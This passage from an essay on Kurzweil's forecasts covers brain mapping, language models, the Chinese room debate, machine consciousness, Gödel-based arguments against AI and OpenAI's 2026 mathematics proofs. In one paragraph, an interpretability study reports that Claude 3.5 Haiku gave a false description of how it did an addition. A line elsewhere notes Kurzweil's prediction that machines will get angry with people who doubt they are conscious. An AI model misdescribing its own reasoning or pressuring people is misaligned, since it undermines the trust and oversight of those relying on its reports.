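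A wiring diagram of a brain is called a connectome. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published one for the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. A year later, another team released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord together, with about 166,000 neurons. For mammals, neuroscientists have detailed maps only of fragments. The MICrONS project described a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex in 2025, with around 84,000 neurons and half a billion connections. The images of a similarly sized fragment of human cortex, published in 2024, took up 1,400 trillion bytes. Kurzweil had allowed roughly the same amount, thousands of trillions of bytes, for the data extracted from an entire brain.

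A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 520,000 times as many as the male fly's map, a gap of 19 doublings. Between the roundworm map in 1986 and the fly map in 2025, the largest complete connectome doubled in size about every 4.3 years on average. At that rate, a human map would be finished early in the next century, while with annual doubling it would be finished in about 2044. Recent progress has been much faster than the average, since the largest complete map in 2023, of a fly larva, had only about 3,000 neurons. One burst of progress is a poor basis for a forecast, but Kurzweil's date for a complete human map was too early at either rate.

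Simulations based on the map of the fly's brain give Cannon some support. Philip Shiu and colleagues took the connections from FlyWire and gave every simulated neuron the same simple electrical behaviour. When they activated the neurons that detect sugar, the model activated the ones that make a real fly extend its mouthparts to feed. They also used the model to identify neurons involved in cleaning the antennae. The wiring alone revealed a good deal about some reflexes. But the model did not learn and had no hormones or body, so it could not reproduce everything a fly does.

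Larger simulations rely on less complete data. In 2025, researchers from Japan and the Allen Institute, which Paul Allen founded, simulated about nine million neurons of mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. They generated the connections from statistics about mouse brains because nobody had mapped a whole mouse cortex. Fugaku took about half a minute to simulate one second of activity. The simulation may help researchers study how signals spread, but it does not show that a simulated cortex could guide an animal through a maze.

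Some MICrONS researchers took a different approach, which did not need the wiring diagram. They trained an artificial neural network on recordings from mice watching videos, and the network then predicted how neurons in the mice's cortex would respond to new videos. Kurzweil had expected effective models of every region of the human brain by the mid-2020s, but neuroscientists remain far from that by either method.

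### Programs that learned from text

AI developers meanwhile made rapid progress without such models. A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, known as a token. For a passage of tokens x1, x2 and so on, training reduces the total

L = −Σ log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)),

which is large when the network gave the actual next token a low probability. After each batch of text, a procedure called backpropagation works out how to change every connection strength so that L falls slightly. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of tokens. They then train the model further on feedback, such as people's ratings of its answers or automatic checks on whether its code works.

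Neural networks owe something to neuroscience. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts based the first artificial neurons on biological ones in 1943, and studies of the visual cortex inspired some early image-recognition networks. But these ideas are decades older than the brain scans Kurzweil was counting on. The transformer, the network design behind most language models since 2017, is not a copy of any known brain circuit, and neuroscientists doubt that the brain uses backpropagation in its standard form.

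Kurzweil can fairly claim to have foreseen the result. In his 2001 essay, he predicted that large neural networks combined with other methods would learn to model the knowledge in written documents. He expected computers to read on their own by the second decade of the century, and people could then have them read all the world's literature. OpenAI's GPT-3, which showed how many tasks a program could learn from text alone, appeared in 2020. Such programs can summarise documents, answer questions about them and write working software, though whether they understand what they read is a separate question.

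Kurzweil had also defended statistical learning from text in his exchange with Shapiro. Google had built an Arabic-English translator by finding correlations in large collections of translated documents, though no one on the team spoke Arabic. Kurzweil said it performed about as well as professional translators. Shapiro replied that it scored only about 0.52 on a scale where 1 matched a human translation, and that pattern recognition could not account for language. Shapiro was right about Google's translator, but later systems learned to write fluent, grammatical prose in many languages without programmed rules of grammar.

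Language models also illustrate the sound part of the genome argument. nanoGPT, a teaching program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, defines and trains a small language model in about 600 lines of code. The trained model has 124 million adjustable numbers, which take up roughly 500 million bytes. Most of what the model can do is therefore in the numbers it learned, and very little is in the initial design. Myers's objection applies here too, since those 600 lines depend on large software libraries and elaborate chips.

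However, the outcome counts against Kurzweil's main route. He ranked learning from the brain above learning from text, and his timetable for human-level machines relied on models of the brain that do not exist. Neural networks also succeeded, although he preferred other methods in 2012. If a machine reaches human level by 2029, he will have been right about the date but partly wrong about the reason. He could reply that a forecast based on many lines of research should not depend on one of them. That is reasonable, but it makes brain scanning much less important to his case than he said it was.

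Allen and Greaves were less accurate on the point they were most certain about. They expected the complexity brake to slow even software built from scratch, because its developers would need a deep theory of cognition. Developers instead built language models before anyone could explain in detail how the models work. The brake may well be slowing neuroscience, but it did not prevent this. David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, had set an even stricter condition in a letter answering Kurzweil, arguing that thought requires emotion and emotion requires a body, so a thinking machine would need something like artificial skin and organs. Programs without bodies can now do much of the work that people do by thinking, even if Gelernter would deny that they think.

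The brake could still matter if human-level ability needs something brains do that current training methods don't. Shapiro mentioned the five-year-old who learns a language from a few months of playground talk. Children still learn from far less language than machines do. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the early teens, while GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times as much. Engineers might close that gap with better training methods, or they might need the brain's own method. They might also never have to close it, because a machine can read far more than a person can.

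If the software continues to come from training, cheaper computing supports Kurzweil's thesis more directly than he expected, because developers can use it to train larger models without waiting for brain scans. But his estimate of the brain's computing capacity then becomes a poor guide to when machines might match human intelligence, because a trained program need not work like a brain.

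## Whether a running program could have a mind

A program that works nothing like a brain might still do everything that people do by thinking. The dispute over strong AI in Searle's sense is about whether such a program would also have a mind. The question matters to Kurzweil's thesis because he expects people to move their own minds onto computers.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) attacked strong AI using the example of a program, written by Roger Schank's group at Yale, that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Because the program held general information about restaurants, it could answer that the man had not eaten the hamburger, although the story never mentions this. Supporters of strong AI claimed that such a program literally understood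 the story, and that it explained how people understand stories.

Searle imagines doing the program's work himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People pass him batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing other symbols back. He doesn't know that the batches are background information, a story and some questions, or that the symbols he returns are answers. With good enough rules, readers outside cannot tell his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands the English and none of the Chinese. He concludes that a computer following the same rules understands nothing either, since it has nothing he lacks.

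Searle retold the story with baskets of symbols in Scientific American (1990) and set out the reasoning in numbered steps:

1. Programs are purely formal. They consist of syntax, meaning rules for handling symbols by their shape.
2. Minds have contents. Thoughts have semantics, meaning that they are about things.
3. Syntax by itself is not enough for semantics.
4. Therefore no program is by itself enough for a mind.

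The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it is narrower than people often suppose. Searle denies only that anything could think solely because it runs a program. He says that a machine can obviously think, because human beings are biological machines, and he allows that Martians might think with a different chemistry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes his aim more broadly, as showing that digital computers cannot understand language or think.

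Strong AI in Searle's sense requires some program P such that everything that runs P understands, so a single thing that runs P without understanding would rule P out. Since the man in the Chinese room could follow the rules of any program, Searle considers him a counterexample to every candidate for P. But this argument works only if the thing that runs the program is also the thing that fails to understand.

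### Testing the premises

The systems reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, is that the man does not understand Chinese but the whole system does. That system includes the man, the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not know that any of the symbols meant "hamburger".

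John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, did not think that memorising the rules changed anything. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) calls the man who has memorised the rules Mr Hyde and the process he carries out in his head Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde does not understand Chinese, but McCarthy contends that Jekyll does if the process meets certain other conditions for understanding. Ordinary computing supports the distinction, because what is true of a computer is not always true of what runs on it. For example, when a modern computer simulates an older one, the simulated machine may crash while the real one keeps running.

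Searle's stronger answer is that the systems reply begs the question. The only reason to say the process understands is that it gives the right answers, and the two sides are arguing about whether right answers are enough. He adds that the same reasoning would credit a stomach with understanding, since one can describe digestion as information processing too. The stomach comparison is weak, because a defender can say that understanding requires the intricate organisation needed for conversation. The charge of begging the question is fair, but it also applies to Searle when he infers that the process doesn't understand from the fact that the man doesn't.

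Schank's colleagues at Yale proposed a different reply, which was to put the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that the computer's symbols would have regular connections with the things they stood for. Searle imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he returns move the legs, but he doesn't know this and learns nothing about the world. He also points out that this is no longer the original thesis, because it adds causal connections with the outside world to the program. He is right about that, so a robot with a mind would not show that strong AI, as he defines it, is true. But he still looks for the understanding in the man inside the robot, which is the step that McCarthy rejected.

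A program might instead reproduce the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Defenders of this brain-simulator reply say that anyone who denies that the program understands Chinese must also deny that the speaker does. Searle imagines a man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in the speaker's brain. The system produces correct answers in Chinese, but he thinks it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of firing but not the brain's "causal powers", the physical properties that produce thought. This is his hardest case because he cannot say what those properties are.

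Philosophers disagree about how simple a thing can be and still have beliefs. McCarthy wrote that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have them. Searle thought any theory with this result must be wrong, because a science of the mind should explain how people differ from thermostats.

Searle's argument depends mostly on his third premise, that syntax is not enough for semantics. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland attacked it in the same issue of *Scientific American* with a parody. A man waves a magnet in a dark room. This produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark, so a nineteenth-century critic might have concluded that such waves are not enough for light. But light does consist of electromagnetic waves, and the man is waving the magnet far too slowly to make visible ones. The parody shows that intuitions about an unfamiliar set-up are poor evidence,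 but it doesn't refute the premise, because physicists had a theory that explained light as electromagnetic waves, and nobody has a comparable theory of how symbols acquire meaning.

### The exchange with Kurzweil

Searle reviewed *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in The New York Review of Books in April 1999, under the title "I Married a Computer". For the sake of argument, he grants everything Kurzweil predicts about what computers will be able to do, but he thinks these abilities have no bearing on whether computers will be conscious.

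Searle uses the example of Deep Blue, which examined 200 million chess positions a second, scored each final position, and picked the move that led to the best one. A man in a room who had never heard of chess could follow the same rules using symbols he did not recognise, and people outside would think he was a fine player. Searle says that Kurzweil confuses simulating a process with duplicating it. He argues that we should no more expect a simulation of the brain to be conscious than we expect a computer simulation of the stomach to digest a pizza.

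Kurzweil answered in a letter that The New York Review of Books published the next month, and at greater length in "Locked in his Chinese Room", his chapter in the collection *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2002), which also reprints Searle's review. He gives a version of the systems reply, arguing that the man is only the central processing unit and that the understanding is spread across the program and the billions of notes the man would have to make. Kurzweil points out that he himself understands English although none of his neurons does.

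The comparison with neurons shows that we can't conclude a whole lacks understanding just because one of its parts does, but it doesn't show that the room understands. Searle replies that neither the man nor the whole system has any way to get from the symbols to what they mean. He does not think neurons raise the same problem, because we already know that brains produce understanding, whatever their parts do.

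Kurzweil also objects that the man would need millions of years. By Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, a person carrying out one instruction a second would take about three million years to do what the brain does in one second. Searle never claimed that anyone could really do this, but the scale is a reason to distrust strong feelings about what such a process would or would not understand. Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, saw in the argument a wide gap between the intuitions of traditional philosophy of mind and the findings of newer sciences.

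Kurzweil and Searle often talk past each other because they use "understanding" differently. Kurzweil treats it as an ability that someone can test. He therefore sees a contradiction in a computer that answers questions in Chinese convincingly but does not understand the language, since a competent questioner would soon expose it. Searle assumes that the machine passes every such test and asks what is happening inside it when it answers. His definition removes the contradiction, but it does not affect Kurzweil's predictions about what machines will do.

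Kurzweil and Searle again talk past each other when they discuss the stomach. Kurzweil says that a properly designed artificial stomach would digest pizza. It would, but only by breaking the food down chemically, which makes it a duplicate in Searle's sense rather than a simulation. Kurzweil proposes a "functionally equivalent" re-creation of the brain. Searle answers that this phrase obscures the question, because a pocket calculator is equivalent to him in the answers it produces but not in the conscious thinking he does to reach them.

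Kurzweil gave a better reply seven years later. When an opponent told him that a simulated rainstorm makes nobody wet, he said that simulated creativity would produce real ideas. A simulated calculation likewise gives a real answer. So it matters whether a mind is more like digestion or arithmetic, and it may be like each in different respects. Working out what a contract implies seems close to arithmetic, while feeling pain might be closer to digestion.

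Searle would not accept even the example of arithmetic, because he thinks computation depends on observers. A banknote is paper whatever people think, but it is money only because people treat it as money. Searle sees computation the same way, since a circuit has voltages and people interpret them as numbers. People do choose what the voltages stand for, but his argument understates how much the circuit itself contributes. Deep Blue's circuits respond to each chess position with a good move, and a wall would not do that however people interpreted it.

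Kurzweil also complains that Searle ignores the machines Kurzweil is writing about, which would copy the brain's methods and run vast numbers of processes at once. Philosophers have generally thought that the Chinese room argument refutes what Shaffer (2009) calls "good old fashioned artificial intelligence", in which programmers write explicit rules for symbols. It is less obvious whether the argument also applies to neural networks, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* treats this objection, the "connectionist reply", separately.

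Searle answers that an ordinary step-by-step computer can carry out any computation that a neural network can. That is correct, but he also holds that minds depend on physical causes, and two machines that compute the same thing can differ physically. A network of physical artificial neurons might therefore have the causal powers he thinks a mind needs, as he accepts in principle. But most of today's neural networks are software running on digital chips, so his argument applies to them as much as to Schank's program.

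In *One Half an Argument*, published on Edge as a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, Kurzweil says that Searle assumes his conclusion. Searle does assume that syntax cannot produce meaning, but Kurzweil assumes that the right organisation can, and neither gives an argument that would persuade someone who started on the other side.

### No detector for consciousness

David Gelernter, the opponent who brought up the rainstorm, is a Yale computer scientist who thinks that thought needs a body. He and Kurzweil debated at MIT in 2006, and the transcript appeared as *Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness* (2006). Gelernter uses "consciousness" to mean private mental states that don't need to have any visible effect, such as recalling a memory just to enjoy it.

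He argues that software is a layer of instructions that people can take from one machine and run on any other, or in a human mind. He says he knows what it is like to be a computer running a program, because he can carry out the same instructions by hand. He can imagine doing so for any program without creating a new centre of consciousness. He argues that he cannot do the same with a brain, because a brain has no separate layer of instructions for him to carry out.

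Kurzweil replies that Gelernter is picturing software as it was in 2006, and that a system with 100 trillion connections working simultaneously would be different. Kurzweil thinks consciousness emerges from that kind of complexity. Gelernter points out that one old computer could do the work of all those processors, only more slowly. If consciousness depends on the program alone, slowing it down should make no difference. This is a problem for Kurzweil's emphasis on parallel machines, though not for someone who thinks the slow computer would be conscious too. Gelernter admits he doesn't know what would happen if he carried out a program billions of pages long, but he sees no reason to expect consciousness.

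He compares the search for another material that could support consciousness with the long search for a substitute for ultramarine. Painters could get this blue pigment only from lapis lazuli, an expensive stone. No law guaranteed that there was another source, but French chemists eventually made a cheap substitute. He thinks that whether another material could support consciousness is also an empirical question, so nobody may assume the answer in advance.

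Nobody knows how to check whether an attempt to build a conscious machine has succeeded. Kurzweil says that no one could build a consciousness detector without making philosophical assumptions. He concedes that passing even an extremely rigorous Turing test would not prove that a machine was conscious, and adds that "we don't absolutely know that people are conscious". He would accept that an entity was conscious if it seemed to be, but he calls this a philosophical position, not a scientific one. He also predicts that people will come to believe machines are conscious, partly because clever machines will get angry with anyone who doesn't. Searle had already objected to this prediction in his 1999 review, noting that he could program his own computer to print "I am conscious".

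Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who chaired the debate, asked each man what would change his mind, but neither gave an answer. Gelernter said that people attribute minds to creatures that resemble them, which is why nobody needs to question a sleeping man to know he has one. Kurzweil replied that a machine modelled on the human brain would be more like a person than any animal is. Such a machine would be closer to a person in language and organisation, but a dog is closer in flesh and evolutionary history. Applying Gelernter's rule to a machine therefore requires deciding which resemblances count.

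### Language models and living brains

Language models answer questions in Chinese by calculating with numbers that represent pieces of text, so they are much closer to Searle's Chinese room than anything that existed in 1980. Researchers can also examine these calculations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku reached some of its answers. When they asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, many of the same internal features, related to smallness and to opposites, were active in all three languages. Other features determined the language of the reply.

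In another test, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features related to Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with features related to California, it answered "Sacramento".

Searle had written that the part of the man that handles Chinese knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle", and has nothing in common with the part that understands English. This poorly describes a program whose internal states track what a sentence is about across languages. But the finding does not refute his third premise. He could say that the features are just more symbols, whose meanings the researchers supplied. Those who think meaning consists in how internal states relate to one another and guide behaviour, though, now have evidence that some of the right relations exist.

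It is hard to learn much from what models say about themselves, because they are trained on huge amounts of human writing about feelings. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a precise calculation of the last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in school, carrying the one.

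Some of the reports language models give about themselves are more accurate. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey added the pattern of activity for a concept to a model's internal state and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials, and it almost never reported one when he had added nothing. A model that does this has some access to its internal states. Whether it experiences anything is a separate question, which Lindsey did not claim to answer.

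Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, proposes an account of what Searle left unexplained, arguing in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that consciousness probably depends on being alive. Nobody can separate a brain's activity from its structure the way engineers separate software from hardware, because the activity keeps altering the structure and the cells that carry signals must also keep themselves alive. Seth believes that the brain constantly predicts the body's state to regulate it, and that emotion and the basic feeling of being alive come from those predictions.

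On this view, current language models are poor candidates for consciousness however well they talk, and people overrate them because intelligence and consciousness go together in humans. Seth does not claim to have proved his case, and he thinks machines would be better candidates if they became more like brains or living things. He made a similar argument for general readers in *The Mythology of Conscious AI* (2026).

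Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role among a system's inputs, outputs and other states, so the material does not matter. They can ask Seth which part of being alive is essential. If it is regulating a body, engineers could build a robot that keeps its own energy and temperature within safe limits. If it is metabolism, Seth has to explain why breaking down sugar should contribute to experience when drawing current from a battery does not. He can answer that functionalists have also not explained why any pattern of computation should produce experience.

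In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues adopted the functionalist assumption that the right computations are enough for consciousness, and drew 14 indicators of it from scientific theories. One is a global workspace, a store of limited capacity whose contents are available to many specialised processes at once. Their analysis suggested that no AI system of the time was conscious, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building a system that had the indicators. Many of them developed the method further in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025). The method gives researchers specific properties to look for, but it does not address the objections of Searle or Seth, who reject its starting assumption.

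The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel expects this disagreement to continue even after machines become much more capable. In *AI and Consciousness* (2025), he argues that developers will soon build systems that are conscious according to some mainstream theories but not others, and that nobody will be able to know which theories are correct. Kurzweil conceded something similar in 2006.

### What Kurzweil would lose

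The Chinese room argument does not refute Kurzweil's fourth premise, that machines will go on to surpass people, because Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. To derive a limit on what machines can do, a critic would have to add that some task requires understanding. Kurzweil comes close to supplying this premise when he says that a competent questioner would soon expose a machine that did not understand. Together with Searle's conclusion, this claim would imply that no program could pass a rigorous Turing test. Neither man accepts both claims, since Searle thinks a machine could give perfect answers without understanding them, and Kurzweil thinks a program could understand.

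Kurzweil's promise of survival is much more vulnerable to Searle's argument. In the 1999 book, Kurzweil wrote that people will be "software, not hardware", and that immortality will be a matter of making frequent backups. If Searle is right, running the backup is not enough to bring the person back. The machine might have the dead person's memories and sense of humour, and tell the family that the transfer had worked, yet experience nothing. By Kurzweil's own account, no objective test could show whether the machine was right, so a person who chose to be copied would be risking their life on a philosophical opinion.

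How far these objections apply to the merger depends on the method. A person who adds devices to a living brain keeps the brain, at least until the devices gradually replace it. Searle has no objection in principle to artificial hardware that duplicates what neurons do, as cochlear implants already do for part of the hearing system. His argument applies to a mind that exists only as a program on a general-purpose computer. Seth's view may be stricter, because an artificial neuron could pass on every signal correctly without being alive.

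The same doubt affects the value of the civilisation Kurzweil expects. He told the MIT audience that morality and law rest on consciousness, because they are concerned with the suffering of conscious beings. If programs can be conscious, people who treat them as tools might cause suffering on an enormous scale. If programs cannot be conscious, a civilisation whose intelligence was almost entirely nonbiological could still solve every scientific problem it took up, but each person who moved into a computer would leave one fewer being able to enjoy the results.

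## Whether some human abilities are beyond any program

Searle granted that a program might answer every question as well as a person, and denied only that it would understand. Other critics argue that no program could perform that well. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose base their argument on a theorem in logic, Hubert Dreyfus on everyday skill, and Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith on the complexity of the brain. If any of them is right, Kurzweil's third premise is false, because there is no software of human-level intelligence for engineers to find.

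### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

Lucas, an Oxford philosopher, published *Minds, Machines and Gödel* in 1961. He starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules so exact that a machine could check every proof. Suppose a formal system F covers basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed how to write a sentence of arithmetic, G, that is true exactly when F does not prove it. If F did prove G, a routine calculation could confirm that the proof exists, so F would also prove that G is false and would be inconsistent. Since F is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true.

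Lucas used the theorem to argue that people are not machines, and Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a machine can prove exactly the arithmetical truths that a certain mathematician can. The machine's proofs make up some formal system F.
2. The mathematician reasons consistently, so F is consistent.
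3. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, G.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. The mathematician can therefore prove something that the machine cannot, which contradicts the first step.

F could be any formal system, so no machine would match the mathematician.

The trouble is in the fourth step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent, or in symbols

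Con(F) → G.

F can prove this conditional too. A consistent F cannot prove Con(F), since it could then prove G. The mathematician has an advantage over the machine only if he knows that F is consistent, and F is supposed to capture all of his mathematical reasoning. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared.

People are not very good at knowing whether a formal system is consistent. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent years deriving arithmetic from a short list of axioms, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them. A formal system that captured everything a mathematician can do might be billions of times longer than Frege's list, and nobody could tell by looking at it whether it was consistent. Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that the argument from Gödel's theorem leaves open the possibility that people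 are machines but cannot find out which ones. Gödel said in a 1951 lecture that either the mind surpasses every machine or there are problems in arithmetic that people can never solve.

Penrose replies that mathematicians make mistakes but can correct them, and that their settled methods are sound. In 1994 he added a version of the argument in which nobody has to inspect F. The mathematician supposes "I am F" and, because he trusts his own methods, infers that F combined with this supposition proves only truths. The Gödel sentence of the combined system must then be true, yet that system cannot prove it. The philosopher David Chalmers answered in 1995 that the mistake is to assume the mathematician can trust his own methods, because a reasoner who is certain of his own soundness falls into contradiction whether or not he is a machine.

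Alan Turing had already noticed that Gödel's theorem restricts only machines that never contradict themselves. A program that guesses, makes mistakes and corrects them, as people do, could assert G without having proved it.

In *Will AI Succeed?*, Rapaport (2022) argues that only a logical or mathematical proof could show that some part of thinking is beyond computation. Everyone accepts one proof of this kind, Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Lucas and Penrose offer the right kind of argument, but it depends on a premise most logicians reject.

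### A brain that does not compute

Penrose concluded that the brain must do something that no computer can simulate. Ordinary quantum mechanics would not be enough, because a quantum computer can solve some problems faster than a conventional one but cannot solve any that a conventional one could never solve. He therefore proposed new physics. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once, until it settles into one of them. Penrose thinks that gravity causes this collapse after a time of about

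τ ≈ ħ/E,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E is the gravitational energy of the difference between the states. He suggests that the outcome of the collapse may be neither random nor computable. With Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist, he placed the process in microtubules, the protein tubes that form part of a cell's scaffolding. To match a common rhythm of brain activity, the superpositions would have to last about 25 milliseconds.

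In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated how quickly contact with the surrounding water and ions would destroy quantum superpositions in the brain. He got about 10^−13 seconds for microtubules and 10^−20 seconds for a firing neuron. The microtubule figure is about 250 billion times too short for Penrose and Hameroff's theory of consciousness.

Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had tested the wrong theory, because he assumed that the superposed states lay 24 nanometres apart, while Penrose and Hameroff assumed a far smaller separation. Their corrected estimate was 10^−5 to 10^−4 seconds. Even the longer time is 250 times shorter than the theory requires, but they suggested that ordered water around the microtubules might protect the superpositions for long enough. Nobody has observed a superposition lasting for milliseconds in a living neuron. Such an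 observation would remove Tegmark's objection, but Penrose would still need evidence that the collapse is not computable.

Kurzweil answers in *The Singularity Is Near* that, even if the brain does rely on quantum effects in microtubules, engineers could build machines that use the same effects. Penrose does not object to such a device in principle, since his argument is against computation rather than artificial minds. But Kurzweil uses the price of ordinary digital calculations to predict when human-level machines will arrive. If machines needed these quantum effects, such calculations would not be enough, and building the machines would require a theory of physics that does not exist yet.

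### Research mathematics in 2026

Penrose expected computers' lack of insight to show in what they do. *Shadows of the Mind* describes a chess position in which a wall of pawns protects the weaker side, which can draw simply by staying behind it. The computer Deep Thought, a predecessor of Deep Blue, opened the wall by taking a rook with one of the pawns, and lost. Research mathematics is another test of this expectation, in the subject Penrose cared about most.

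FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level problems written by mathematicians. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best program solved about 5 per cent of the original 50 problems in July 2025. Epoch AI published a corrected set of 43 in June 2026. Three months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on it and then solved the last problem that no program had solved. The problems have definite answers that a computer can check, so the score shows that Astra can find the right answers, but it doesn't show whether Astra can write a sound proof.

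OpenAI's later results are proofs. On 6 October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It claims full solutions for 63 per cent of the families, or about 234, and special cases for another 27 per cent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the claimed full solutions cover about 6 per cent of them. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

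About 42 per cent of the main results, or roughly 156, came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Only people or other language models can assess the arguments for the other 216 or so. A missing Lean proof is not a sign of error. Epoch AI describes an 18-page paper that could cite a deep theorem, while the Lean version had to prove the theorem from first principles because Lean's library did not contain it.

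A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a wrong sign, and it revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. But he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about those without Lean versions. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant. Only one of the seven had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

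Lean confirms that a piece of code proves a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement means what the paper claims. Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed this for the new results. In September OpenAI had announced an earlier proof, that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in a finite time. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues compared that paper with its Lean code in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that the paper claims more at some points than the code proves, so the code does not guarantee the written argument. Hansen nonetheless thinks the code contains a genuine solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

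The most thoroughly checked of the major October results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model's proof rules out any zero with a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a thin region that narrows as the imaginary part grows. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for a mistranslation. Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the check.

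A Lean proof is equally valid whoever wrote it, so it cannot show how much help the program had. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland thinks people should treat this claim as unverified until they can use the model and repeat the results. The zeta result did not come from the standard procedure, and people edited the paper to make it easier to read.

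Unless OpenAI has badly misdescribed its methods, programs can now find proofs that leading mathematicians had looked for without success. This is strong evidence against the expectation that computers would fail at mathematics for lack of insight. It does not refute the argument from Gödel's theorem, whose conclusion is only that no single machine could prove everything people can, even if every particular theorem could be proved by some machine. No list of results could settle whether that conclusion is true. A program could print any finite list of theorems, so mathematicians' past results cannot show that they surpass every program, and a program's results cannot show that it can prove everything mathematicians might ever prove.

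Another October manuscript claims that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. The proof is 62 pages long and depends on two other new results that nobody has confirmed. If the proof is correct, no program can do this task, but nobody has shown that people can do it either. Lucas and Penrose's argument requires a task that people can do and programs cannot, and Gödel's theorem does not provide one.

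### Dreyfus and practical know-how

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who taught at MIT and then Berkeley, began criticising AI in the 1960s and published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. At the time, most researchers wanted to give computers facts and explicit rules. Drawing on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus argued that people cope with the world mainly through know-how, which comes from having a body, needs and a place in a society. He argued that rules cannot replace this know-how, because someone who follows a rule must also judge when it applies. If a second rule decides that, a third must decide when to use the second, and so on. In his view, people avoid this regress because they see directly what matters in a situation.

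Dreyfus tested this idea on Roger Schank's restaurant program, which Searle also used as his example. He asked whether it could determine if the waitress wore clothes, or if she walked forwards or backwards to the table. Nobody had written those facts into the program. A programmer could add them, but there would always be more, and the program would also need a way to select the ones that mattered on a given occasion.

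Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, described how people acquire a skill. A learner driver changes gear at a set speed, while an experienced driver responds to the sound of the engine and the feel of the road without consulting a rule. The brothers asked Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, to add up numbers read aloud at about one a second while playing chess at five seconds a move. Although the sums kept him from analysing the game consciously, he still held his own against a slightly weaker master.

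Dreyfus's criticism was accurate about rule-based AI. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to enter common sense into a computer by hand. After decades of work and millions of entries, it still had nothing like a child's grasp of ordinary situations. But even if Dreyfus was right about how people do something, a machine may not have to do it the same way. Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played by intuition, and Deep Blue beat him by sheer calculation.

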